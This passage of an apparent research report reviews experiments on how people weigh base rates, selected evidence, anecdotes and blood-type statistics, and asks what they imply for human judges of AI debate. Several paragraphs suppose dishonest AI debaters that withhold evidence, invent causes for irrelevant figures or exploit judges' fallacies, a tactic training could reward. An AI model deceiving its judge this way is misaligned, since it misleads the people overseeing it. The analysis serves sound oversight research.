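Some commentators took Koehler's critique further than others. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) argues that the base-rate fallacy depends on a laboratory set-up in which every fact is clearly either a base rate or evidence about the individual, and that the fallacy may be impossible to define in natural settings. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) finds much of the critique persuasive but defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard.

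The defence of the standard seems right for AI debate. The judge's goal is clearly to find the correct answer, so most of the worry about people's unknown goals does not apply, though the worry about reference classes remains.

### Measuring one person at a time

Most of these experiments compare groups and assume that participants believe the base rate they read. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, measured beliefs directly. In their first experiment, 107 people each drew a bar chart showing how likely they thought each possible proportion of red chips in a bag was. They then saw four red chips and one blue, and drew the chart again. Howe and colleagues used the two charts to estimate how much weight each person gave to their earlier beliefs and to the chips.

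About half of the people (51%) almost completely ignored the prior beliefs they had just drawn, and 18% gave them nearly full weight. In the third experiment, some people saw a chart of the average prior from the first experiment, while others had to draw their own. Those who saw the chart gave the prior more weight: 26% almost ignored it and 41% gave it nearly full weight, compared with 44% and 23% of those who drew their own.

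In the second experiment, however, 39% of participants almost ignored the prior they were shown, and only 3% gave it nearly full weight. The prior came from a previous participant, who reported that about 80% of the chips were usually red. Some people may have doubted this stranger's report, as a judge may doubt a debater's claim.

Howe and colleagues model a person's prior as a mixture of the prior the person stated and a flat prior, in which every proportion is equally likely. The stated prior made up 39% of the mixture in the second experiment and 32% in the third. In the cab problem, the same mixture would correspond to a b of about 0.3.

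Many people also gave the chips too little weight, a tendency that psychologists call conservatism. This matters for the model, which can include a second weight, c, on the evidence:

$$\ln(\text{judge's odds}) = b \times \ln(\text{prior odds}) + c \times \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

If b and c are both 0.5, the judge is less confident than she should be but always picks the right debater, because her verdict depends on the ratio of the two weights. In the cab problem, she picks the wrong debater when b is less than about 0.80 times c. Howe and colleagues found no clear relationship between the two weights, so someone who neglects base rates does not reliably make up for it by giving the evidence less weight too.

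Asking people for probabilities may also miss part of the problem. In the bus case, people were more willing to rule against the company on a witness's testimony than on an equally strong base rate. English and colleagues found this preference even when both kinds of evidence gave a 98% chance that the company was responsible, and when participants imagined deciding the case themselves. Their results do not give a value for b, because people judged each kind of evidence separately.

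### How much weight people typically give

The table converts the main results into values of b, assuming that people give the other evidence its correct weight.

| Experiment | Typical answers | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|
| Cab problem, share of cabs | 80% | 0 |
| Engineers and lawyers | 50% and 55%, for base rates of 30% and 70% | 0.12 |
| Bag of chips with a stated prior | Full distributions | 0.3 |
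| Cab problem, share of accidents | 60% | 0.57 |
| Bar-Hillel's seven versions | 60% overall (38% to 75%) | 0.57 (1.08 to 0.17) |
| Ajzen's course enrolments | 65% and 36%, for base rates of 70% and 30% | 0.70 |

A reasonable estimate of b is 0 to 0.3 for a bare statistic that competes with more specific evidence, and about 0.6 for one that suggests a cause or seems as relevant as the other evidence. The first estimate is less certain because it depends on a few famous puzzles and a rough conversion of the results from the bags of chips.

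Both estimates are below the 0.80 that the cab problem requires, but the higher one leads to fewer wrong verdicts. If b is 0, the judge reaches the wrong verdict whenever the witness is right between 50% and 85% of the time. If b is 0.6, this happens only when the witness is right between about 74% and 85% of the time. An honest debater should therefore explain the cause of a base rate whenever it can. But a dishonest debater can invent a cause for an irrelevant figure, and these experiments do not show whether people would notice.

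### From puzzles to debates

Mandel (2014) observes that most psychological research on Bayesian reasoning since the 1970s has used one type of problem, in which people receive a base rate and one or two figures about the evidence, then work out a probability. This is a good way to measure how much weight people give a base rate that a neutral experimenter states and nobody disputes. It cannot show how often misweighting the base rate would change a verdict, because researchers tend to choose numbers for which the base rate and the other evidence conflict.

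In a debate, one side would explain why the base rate matters and the other would dispute this. The explanation could raise b well above the values in the table. The rebuttal could lower b again, either with a fair objection to the reference class or with the appealing but wrong argument from the witness's accuracy. Of these experiments, the one Bar-Hillel describes is the closest to a debate. Half of its participants chose the witness alone after reading the correct argument, but they only read short statements and could not ask questions or see one side answer the other.

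Tversky and Kahneman report that base rates have more effect when the same person sees several problems with different base rates than when each person sees only one. However, Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel found that this procedure makes people give more weight to whatever varies between the problems, even when it is irrelevant. If a debater's emphasis on a base rate works the same way, it would help the honest side in the cab problem, but it would also help a dishonest debater whose base rate comes from the wrong reference class.

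## Laboratory experiments on selected evidence

A judge can misjudge selected evidence by failing to notice the selection, or by noticing it but correcting her estimate too little. An opposing debater who points out the selection should fix the first error, but may not fix the second. Economists have run experiments that help distinguish the two errors, because the experimenter knows the correct answer and pays participants for coming close to it.

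### Evidence that is not on the screen

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which participants estimated the average of six numbers. A computer drew each number at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

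In one task the first number was 150, so most people guessed high, and the computer then showed them 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers must both have been below 100, or the computer would have shown them. Numbers below 100 average 70, so the best estimate was

$$\frac{150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70}{6} = 110$$

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The average answer was 119. A control group of 38 people had the same information, but with a 70 on the screen in place of each missing number, and their average answer was 110. So people could do the arithmetic once they saw a value for every number.

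Few people consistently corrected about halfway, though an average of 119 might suggest that most did. Across three versions of the experiment, with 224 participants, about a third mostly gave roughly the correct answer, and 51 people mostly averaged the visible numbers. Many of the others were inconsistent from task to task. Among those who followed a consistent rule, 87% either were exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely.

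Telling people the true average after each of several practice tasks did not reduce the error. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the answers of two other people who had the same information, and most kept their own answers.

Enke then looked into whether people had overlooked the missing numbers or had considered them but couldn't correct for them. One test showed people four of eight numbers, chosen at random, so working out that the missing numbers had an expected average of 100 took no reasoning about selection. People ignored the missing numbers about as often as before.

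Another test made the visible numbers harder to average, for example 150, 104, 148 and 114 instead of four 130s. Every missing number was still a 70, so the correction was equally easy, but people neglected the missing numbers more. The arithmetic seems to have distracted them, and a debate full of figures could distract a judge in the same way.

The test closest to a selection argument added a one-sentence hint telling participants to also pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for the answer that ignores the missing numbers. The hint lowered the median from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average from 0.5 to 0.3. In the task above, 0.5 corresponds to an answer of 120, and 0.1 to an answer of 112.

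The hint did not tell people what the missing numbers were likely to be, but most could work that out. When Enke asked separately for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of people got it right. Most of the problem therefore seems to have been failing to notice the missing numbers, though some people still made large errors after the hint. Enke designed the task to make the correction easy, and expects it to be much harder in real life.

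A vivid case may be harder to discount than a list of numbers. Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett reported in 1980 that people generalised from one memorable case to a whole group even when the experimenters had told them the case was not typical.

Selection can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) studied an investment game in which people could learn from the results of other people's investments. Investors tend to avoid projects that look bad, so the recorded results are better than they would be if every project had received investment. Participants neglected this and were too optimistic.

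Their error was larger when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because such investors avoid more of the bad projects. It was smaller when investors had more similar information. If debaters are like investors in this respect, a more capable debater will produce a more misleading record, because it is better at recognising which evidence to omit.

### Suspicion of silence

In theory, hiding evidence should not work for someone who is trying to persuade. Suppose a seller knows a product's grade, from 1 to 5, and can either prove it or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 will prove that too, and so on down the scale until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling, and it depends on buyers assuming the worst when a seller says nothing.

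*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple game between a sender and a receiver. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. An AI debater would not need to make such predictions, since training would reward it for withholding information when judges didn't notice it was missing.

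Products often have more than one feature that matters to buyers. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders disclosed more when there were two features, but receivers became no more suspicious of what was left out.

### How far people correct for selection

A debater with plenty of evidence never has to be silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that works much like the example of the five successful patients. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The rest were marked B, C or D, and D was the strongest sign of a yellow urn.

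The sender saw the colour of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, then showed the receiver at most one ball or at most three, depending on the version. The receiver knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, and estimated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate estimates, while senders earned more for high ones, whatever the colour of the urn.

If the sender has drawn only one ball and it is an A, the probability that the urn is red is 82%. If the sender has 50 balls to choose from and always shows the best one, that ball will be an A more than 99% of the time even when the urn is yellow, so seeing an A leaves the probability of red at about 50%.

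Receivers who saw an A estimated 82% on average in the first case, which is exactly right, and 64% in the second. The correct answer in the second case was slightly above 50%, because some senders held back their As when the urn was yellow. Estimates in that case were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

These receivers had noticed the selection, since they trusted the same letter less when the sender had more balls to choose from, but they didn't adjust enough. Farina and colleagues compared the versions without selection to those with 10 or 50 balls, for evidence that looked equally good. In three of the four comparisons, receivers lowered their estimates by about two thirds of the correct amount, and in the fourth by 80% of that amount. They had already completed 15 practice rounds, with feedback each time on every ball the sender could have shown.

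An older experiment, *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects*, found a similar pattern. Buyers bid on a prospect with two possible outcomes, and the seller disclosed only one of them. Buyers bid less when the seller had chosen which outcome to disclose, but still paid more, relative to the prospect's expected value, when they saw the higher outcome.

A judge who makes two thirds of the needed correction may still reach the wrong verdict. If the five successes came from a pile of 20 records and she made two thirds of the correction on the logarithmic scale, she would treat them as evidence of about 12 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 10, she would narrowly favor the wrong debater.

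However, the average may hide large differences between people. Farina and colleagues show that their results fit a mixture of receivers who correct fully and receivers who take the evidence at face value. For example, if a third of receivers answered 82% and the rest answered 55%, the average would be 64%. A majority vote would then usually be right, because most receivers reason correctly. But if every judge made only two thirds of the needed correction, a whole panel could agree on the wrong answer. Enke's results also suggest a mixture, but with fewer people reasoning correctly until they get a hint.

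Receivers' errors were about as large when senders stayed silent as when they showed selected evidence. When senders could show every ball but showed none, receivers' estimates were 10 to 15 points too high. But senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from almost never stayed silent, so selection caused more error overall. For the same reason, requiring debaters to present a full quota of evidence would do little against a debater with a lot of evidence to choose from.

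Some senders chose not to mislead. In the two versions that Farina and colleagues describe in most detail, 9% and 17% of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow. This made the evidence more informative than theory predicts, but it lowered their earnings. In one of these versions, they earned an average of 32 points a round, while senders who simply showed their best balls earned 60. Training AI debaters on verdicts would also penalise such restraint, so a judge could expect less of it from them than from students.

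### What competition repairs and what it leaves

Competition could help by bringing out more evidence, or by making people think harder about what they see. Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, describes a joint experiment with Stefan Penczynski in which 160 students bought and sold imaginary products. Each product was worth between 200 and 1,000 points, and only the seller knew its exact value. As evidence, the seller had ten numbers scattered around the true value and could show the buyer any of them. The buyer then bid, under rules that made it best to bid what the product seemed to be worth. Some buyers faced a single seller, while others saw evidence from four sellers and chose one to buy from.

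Competition made sellers more open but also made buyers less careful. Sellers showed an average of 6.2 pieces of evidence when there were four sellers and 4.7 when there was only one. With one seller, the evidence averaged 75 points above the true value, but buyers discounted it by 67 points and so bid close to the true value. With four sellers, the chosen seller's evidence was only 39 points too high, but buyers discounted it by just 14 points and overbid by 25. They earned hardly any more than buyers who had no choice of seller.

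Zhang tested several explanations for buyers' lack of care, using 93 new buyers. Buyers were no more careful when their bids did not affect any seller's earnings, so they were probably not just being generous to sellers who showed them a lot. A feeling of control from choosing a seller probably doesn't explain it either, because buyers were no more careful when the experimenters chose for them.

In the most revealing version, buyers saw four products side by side, but all the evidence came from sellers who had faced no competition. That evidence was 74 points too high on average. Buyers discounted it by less than one point and overbid by 56.

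In a later paper on this research, *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) attribute the result to framing. Merely describing a situation as competitive made buyers less sceptical. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer. A judge who knows she is watching a debate might likewise assume that the opponent has already dealt with any misleading evidence.

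Sheth (2021), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found a more favourable result, with competition improving both what senders disclosed and how well receivers did.

Sellers in a market are also weaker opponents than debaters. Each seller in Zhang's experiment had a different product, and none could reveal what a rival had withheld or explain how the rival had chosen its evidence. The theory that competition protects even naive decision makers applies only when parties have opposed interests and can prove the missing facts. Zhang deliberately studied a milder kind of competition, so the experiment does not test that theory, but it does show that people can become less careful just because there are several sellers.

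### When someone points out the selection

Two AI debaters argue about the same question, so one can tell the judge how the other chose its evidence. The experiments suggest that it matters how much the debater explains. Enke's hint only drew attention to the missing numbers. It removed most of the error for a typical participant but left some people with large errors. Farina and colleagues told receivers the size of the pile, and most groups corrected by about two thirds. Enke's control group, which saw a likely value for each missing number, made almost no error on average.

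The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that a debater should work out for the judge how much weight the selected evidence deserves, rather than only objecting to cherry-picking or stating how much evidence there was to choose from.

However, participants had no reason to doubt what the experimenters told them about the missing evidence. In a debate, the judge hears about missing evidence from a debater who wants to win, and the other side may dispute it. None of these experiments had one person argue that the evidence was selected and another argue that it was not, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would remain after a rebuttal.

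More suspicion is also not always better. In another version of Zhang's experiment, sellers could pay for five extra pieces of evidence without the buyer knowing. They did so about a third of the time, and their most common choice was then to show exactly ten pieces, the total an ordinary seller would have. A buyer could easily mistake this for full disclosure, but the ten pieces were on average 54 points too high.

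Buyers who faced a single seller under these rules became more sceptical, and on average they bid within two points of the true value. *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025) likewise concludes that buyers' scepticism sometimes adjusts appropriately, and that people may be less naive when something prompts them to look closely.

But the accurate average in Zhang's experiment came from two opposite errors. Buyers overbid by 28 points in the first five rounds and underbid by 25 in the last five. Participants swapped roles in between, so the later buyers had already spent five rounds as sellers, choosing which evidence to show. This may have made them too suspicious, although buyers who dislike risk would also bid less than they think a product is worth.

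## Persuasion experiments: anecdotes against statistics

An anecdote is usually selected evidence too, since whoever tells it could have told a different one. The earlier example of training assumed that an anecdote can sway a judge more than a stronger base rate. Researchers in communication and psychology have tested a similar idea for decades. They typically give some people an anecdote supporting a claim and others a statistic supporting it, then measure how far each group accepts the claim. Taken together, these experiments do not show a general preference for anecdotes.

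### Which kind of evidence persuades more

The early evidence favoured anecdotes. *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (Hoeken, 2001) reports that in 1994 Baesler and Burgoon found 19 experiments that directly compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more convincing in 13 and statistics in only two.

A count like this leaves out how large each experiment was and how big a difference it found. Allen and Preiss (1997) instead pooled the results of 15 investigations in a meta-analysis and found that statistics had a small advantage, with a correlation of 0.101. At that correlation, someone who reads a statistic has about a 56% chance of being more persuaded than someone who reads an anecdote.

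Baesler and Burgoon suspected that anecdotes had been persuasive because they were easier to picture. They wrote vivid and dull versions of both anecdotes and statistics, and found that statistics were more convincing when the two were equally vivid.

Hoeken found the same in an experiment with 324 people. They read a newspaper article in which the mayor of the Dutch town of Doetinchem predicted that a planned cultural centre would make a profit within four years. In one version, his evidence was a centre in Groningen that had done so. In another, it was a study of 27 Dutch centres, which on average had made a profit within four years. Both arguments were 75 words long, and readers found them equally vivid. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of the mayor's claim at 4.17 after the statistic and 3.67 after the anecdote.

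Hoeken deliberately chose a weak anecdote. Groningen is much larger than Doetinchem, has a university and is in a different part of the country. So one argument was clearly better than the other, which is rare in this research. The better argument, the statistical one, was also more persuasive. It was a base-rate argument, since it was about how such centres usually turn out. However, Hoeken tested only one topic, with one example of each kind of argument.

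A third version of the article gave causes, for example that a popular cinema in a nearby town had burnt down. Readers thought this argument about as strong as the statistic, but it persuaded them no better than the anecdote. In an experiment on AIDS that Hoeken describes, an explanation of why casual contact does not spread the virus corrected more false beliefs than a statistical study of families in which nobody had caught it. The laboratory experiments suggested that people give a base rate more weight when they can see a cause behind it. Hoeken's result suggests that a debater should give the cause along with the figure, not in place of it.

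The average also combines topics with different results. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that which type of evidence is more persuasive depends on how emotionally engaged people are. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the issue involved a severe threat, health or the readers themselves. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected other people.

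Most judges of AI debates will have no personal stake in the answer, which should favour statistics. But debates about medicine or serious dangers could favour anecdotes, and a judge who cares a lot about the answer won't necessarily be less swayed by them. Freling (2014) found in four studies that high involvement in a decision can make people rely more on anecdotes if they also feel vulnerable.

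Results also depend on what researchers measure. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a 2015 meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on what people intended to do. A debate verdict is a belief about which answer is right, so this is mildly encouraging for judges' handling of statistical arguments.

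But some beliefs may be more open to anecdotes than others. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narratives affected people's intentions and made them think environmental risks were greater. Statistics affected attitudes less consistently. Their effect was stronger when the figures were local, which fits Bar-Hillel's view that people use a base rate when it seems relevant to the case. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that narratives were generally persuasive, but the evidence comparing them with statistics was mixed.

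Statistics probably do well in these experiments, even though most people ignore the base rate in the cab problem, because each reader usually sees only one kind of evidence. In the experiment on engineers and lawyers, people used the base rate correctly until they also read a description. A debate can show the same judge a base rate on one side and an anecdote on the other. In that respect, it is more like the cab problem than the article about Doetinchem. The persuasion experiments show that people can appreciate a statistic, but they provide less evidence about what happens when a debater uses an anecdote against it.

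### What people remember a day later

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions straight after the message. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) also measured them a day later. Participants considered three imaginary products, each with positive and negative reviews. Every possible number of positive reviews was equally likely, so before learning anything else, participants' best estimate was a 50% chance that a randomly chosen review was positive.

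For one product, participants then saw a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a story, a single randomly selected review with a description of the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin got stale fish and a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. For the third product, they learned nothing more. They estimated the chance that a random review was positive, then did so again the next day without being shown the information a second time. Accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $30.

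The table shows how far the average estimate moved from 50% in the direction of the evidence, among the 985 people in the final sample.

| Evidence | Immediate effect | Effect after one day | Share of effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 33% |

The version published in 2024 gives 32% for stories and the same 73% for statistics.

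People responded sensibly at first. The correct effect was 22.0 points on average for the statistics and 18.7 for the stories, counting only the rating and not the description. By the next day, a single review had more than twice as much influence as a statistic based on several reviews.

This happened because people forgot statistics more often than stories. When asked what they remembered about a product, 61% of people recalled that they had seen a story and whether it was positive or negative, but only 27% did so for a statistic. Only 7% could give the exact figures. Among people who remembered the kind of evidence and its direction, the effect of statistics lasted about as well as that of stories.

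Graeber and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar memories. People easily forget which product had 4 positive reviews out of 13, but they can easily connect a story about stale fish to the restaurant. The gap between stories and statistics grew when the researchers increased the number of products from one to three and then to six.

This could matter for debates that run over several days, or whose judges vote some time after reading them. Suppose one debater uses a statistic like these and the other uses a story pointing the other way. If the effects simply offset each other, the judge would lean about 2 points towards the statistic on the first day and nearly 7 points towards the story on the second. This is only a rough illustration, because no participant saw both kinds of evidence about the same product.

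A judge who rereads the transcript before voting would be much less vulnerable to forgetting. She may still confuse similar figures in a long debate, but an experiment with a one-day delay cannot show how much people forget within one sitting.

Graeber and colleagues also found that asking people to imagine a typical review as they read the statistics increased the statistics' effect a day later, though not immediately. An honest debater could do something similar by describing a typical case alongside a base rate, but the technique would presumably work just as well for a misleading figure.

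### What remains of a discredited anecdote

In theory, a debater can counter an irrelevant anecdote by showing that it is irrelevant. The judge should then return to what she believed before hearing it. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether people return to their earlier beliefs in this way.

In their main experiment, 1,500 participants estimated what percentage of analysts had a positive view of each of four imaginary companies. The best starting estimate was again 50%. For each company, participants received one analyst's recommendation, which had a 50% chance of being about a different company. Two recommendations contained only a verdict that the company was good or bad. The other two came with a story, such as a paragraph praising the skill and integrity of the company's leaders.

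After making their estimates, participants learned whether each recommendation was about the right company, and estimated again. If it was about another company, the correct answer was 50%. People who had seen a bare recommendation were still 1.3 points away from 50% on average, in the direction of the recommendation. Those who had seen a story were 4.2 points away.

In a follow-up experiment, 99.3% of people confirmed every time that they had read the correction, but the stories still moved them by 4.3 points. Even when people knew before seeing the story that it was about another company, it moved them by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for a bare recommendation.

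The stories' larger effect depended on the praise or criticism in them. When Musolff and colleagues replaced it with dry details about the company's offices and products, stories no longer had a reliably larger effect than bare recommendations. Memory seems to work differently, since people in the product-review experiment also remembered neutral stories much better than statistics.

Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story about a good company brings other good companies to mind, which raises people's starting estimate before they consider the recommendation. In Bayesian terms, the story changes the prior odds as well as supplying a likelihood ratio. A correction can remove the likelihood ratio without reversing the change in the prior odds.

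Most of the effect came from participants who admitted that the irrelevant story had influenced them but evidently could not undo its influence. Those who denied using it were still about 1 point off. People were also slightly more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation with no story, which is another reason to be careful about giving confident jurors more weight.

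A single discredited anecdote has little effect on a debate. A judge who should be at 50% but ends up at 54.2% has odds of 1.18 to 1, so the anecdote would change her verdict only if the rest of the evidence was almost evenly balanced. But a debater could tell several anecdotes. If each had the same effect and the effects accumulated, five would move her from even odds to about 2.3 to 1, even after the opponent had discredited them all. Musolff and colleagues did not test whether the effects accumulate.

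Rebuttals in a debate may also work less well than the corrections in the experiment, because they come from a debater rather than a neutral experimenter. A selection argument claims only that the anecdote is weaker evidence than it seems, not that it is irrelevant, so a judge who accepts the argument can still give the anecdote some weight. On the other hand, participants knew nothing else about the companies, and an anecdote might have less effect on a judge who has plenty of good evidence.

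Musolff and colleagues think statistics may be a weak reply to false stories, and suggest telling a counter-story. A counter-story could help an honest debater, but a dishonest one can usually find a good anecdote too. The suggestion makes more sense if the counter-story is typical and the debater also gives the figure that shows this.

Persuaders seem to know that words have an advantage over numbers. Musolff and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michael Thaler, Mattie Toma and Victor Yaneng Wang, in which experts were much more likely to choose words over numbers when they wanted to persuade than when they wanted to inform.

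### Base rates about social groups

A statistic can also fail to persuade because people dislike hearing it. As the surgery example showed, people criticise others for drawing a conclusion from a base rate about men and women, yet draw the same conclusion themselves. The experiments in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* give some idea of how far this problem extends.

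In the first experiment, 93% of 199 participants said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated a statement by someone who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The average rating was 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7 for how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement was.

Other participants gave percentages. They were told that one member of a man-woman pair was a doctor and the other a nurse, and on average they put the chance that the man was the doctor at 69%. Those who then learned that the man had performed surgery put his chance at 86%. Those who instead learned that the woman had performed surgery put her chance at 78%. So people used the base rate, but less than they should have. Their own estimates of how many doctors and nurses perform surgery implied 88% for the man and 72% for the woman, about twice the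 difference they gave.

The hostility did not extend to butchers, firefighters or construction workers. Average ratings for these jobs were only slightly below the midpoint of the scale, and at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to have the job. Base rates cannot fully explain the difference, because the proportion of men is similar among butchers and doctors. The researchers suggest that people may object more when a profession has high status and strong norms about equality.

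There is therefore little reason to expect this reaction in debates about software, cabs or cultural centres. It is a more serious concern in debates about topics like crime or hiring, where the base rates may concern social groups. Even there, a judge may think less badly of an AI debater than of a person. The researchers point out that participants may have reasoned that someone who makes such a statement is more likely to be sexist than a statistician. That inference is weaker if the judge knows the debater had to argue for its side.

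Working through the numbers first may also help. In another experiment, 348 people estimated the probability that a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot, and later judged the statement about doctors. They were still critical, but less so, with an average rating of 3.3.

Statistics may be at a disadvantage in moral and political disagreements more generally. Timmerman Report's *scientists love data and data reveal most people prefer anecdotes* (2021) describes research in which people thought opponents who argued from personal experience were more rational than those who argued from facts. This measures respect, though, and people may respect an opponent without changing their minds.

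People can also give base rates too much weight. Cao and colleagues (2017) described a charity that invites people to an event based only on whether they are doctors or nurses. Once you know a woman is a doctor, the fact that most doctors are men makes no difference to her chance of an invitation. Yet participants rated a female doctor's chance at 4.4 out of 7 and a male doctor's at 6.2.

The error for men and women almost disappeared when the researchers made three changes together: they stopped mentioning the base rate, stopped mentioning that the charity would invite more men, and described each person more distinctly. They explained the first change by saying that people may assume a fact is relevant because someone mentioned it. A dishonest debater could exploit this by quoting a true base rate that no longer matters.

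### Facts in persuasion by AI

Experiments with AI persuaders provide some of the strongest evidence that facts persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. In each conversation, they told the model to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the person's moral values and simply being as persuasive as possible.

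Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be persuasive. Strategies that led the models to make more factual claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

The effects of talking to GPT-4o lasted longer than those of the product-review statistics. After a month, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change, whereas the statistics had lost 73% of their effect in a day. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people may remember a fact better when it is part of an argument.

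Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than these debaters. It also made far more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

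In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

These results count against the idea that a judge will ignore facts and follow the best story. They are less reassuring about base rates, because a factual claim can be a detail about a single event rather than a statistic. And if people respond mainly to how many claims they hear, a debater with one decisive base rate could lose to an opponent with two dozen minor facts. Strict word limits would reduce this risk. The persuaders in these experiments also had no opponent, so their conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate.

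A more basic problem with using persuasion experiments to predict debate verdicts is that most of them measure how far a message changes people's minds, not whether it should have. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought it had lied or made things up (0.05).

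A judge who likes statistics is therefore not necessarily good at choosing between them. She would need that skill whenever both debaters cite true base rates from different reference classes, for example if one counts cabs and the other counts accidents.

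## Courtroom evidence

Lawyers face an opponent, unlike the AI persuaders in those experiments, and laypeople often decide between the two sides. Trials differ from AI debates in important ways, such as the high standard of proof in criminal cases, but jurors hear opposing arguments about statistics.

Many of these statistics concern a match between a suspect's blood, hair or DNA and a trace from the crime scene. An expert tells the jury how rare the matching feature is. This figure, called an incidence rate, differs from a base rate because it is used to calculate the likelihood ratio, not the prior odds. If a guilty person would certainly match and 1% of innocent people would match by chance, the likelihood ratio is 100.

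### Two wrong arguments about a blood type

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, asked 73 undergraduates to read about a murder in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. The killer's blood was of a type that one person in 100 has. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbours was wearing a bandage, and put the probability of his guilt at 10%. The detective then learned that this man had the rare blood type. By Bayes' rule, his new odds should be

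$$\frac{10}{90} \times \frac{100}{1} = \frac{100}{9}$$

which is a probability of 92%.

The students read two incorrect arguments about the blood type. The prosecution argued that only 1% of people have this blood type, so there is only a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime and a 99% chance that the suspect is guilty. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, the error of treating the chance that an innocent man would match as the chance that a man who matches is innocent. It therefore leaves out the prior odds, as a judge with a b of 0 does.

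The defence argues that about 2,000 people in a city of 200,000 have this blood type, so the match has little relevance because it shows only that the suspect is one of them. This argument, known as the defence attorney's fallacy, overlooks the fact that almost none of the others were suspects. Someone who accepts it leaves the probability at 10%, like a judge who gives the evidence a weight (c) of 0.

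The prosecution's answer was wrong by 7 percentage points and the defence's by 82. Yet 50 of the 73 students marked the defence argument as correct, and only 21 marked the prosecution's as correct. Fourteen accepted both, and just 16 rejected both.

On average, the students thought the detective should put the probability at 28%. That corresponds to a c of about 0.27, but answers varied widely, and many students did not move from 10%. A judge who answered 28% in a debate about whether this man was the killer would pick the wrong debater.

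Students did not always use an argument they had marked as correct. Only three ever answered 99%, whereas 48 answered 10% at least once. Even among the 37 students who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 answered 10%. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students may have noticed something wrong with the argument and dismissed the blood evidence along with it. If so, a debater who overstates good evidence can lead judges to dismiss it.

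The order of the arguments also mattered. Students who read the prosecution argument first gave an average of 42%, which fell to 29% after they read the defence argument. Those who read the defence argument first gave an average of 18%, which rose only to 20% after they read the prosecution argument.

Neither side made the correct argument, so the experiment cannot show whether that argument would have won. It does show that two opposing errors need not cancel out. Thompson and Schumann remark that a lawyer who fears the prosecutor's fallacy might do well to "fight fallacy with fallacy". AI debaters trained on verdicts could learn the same tactic.

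### How the police found the suspect

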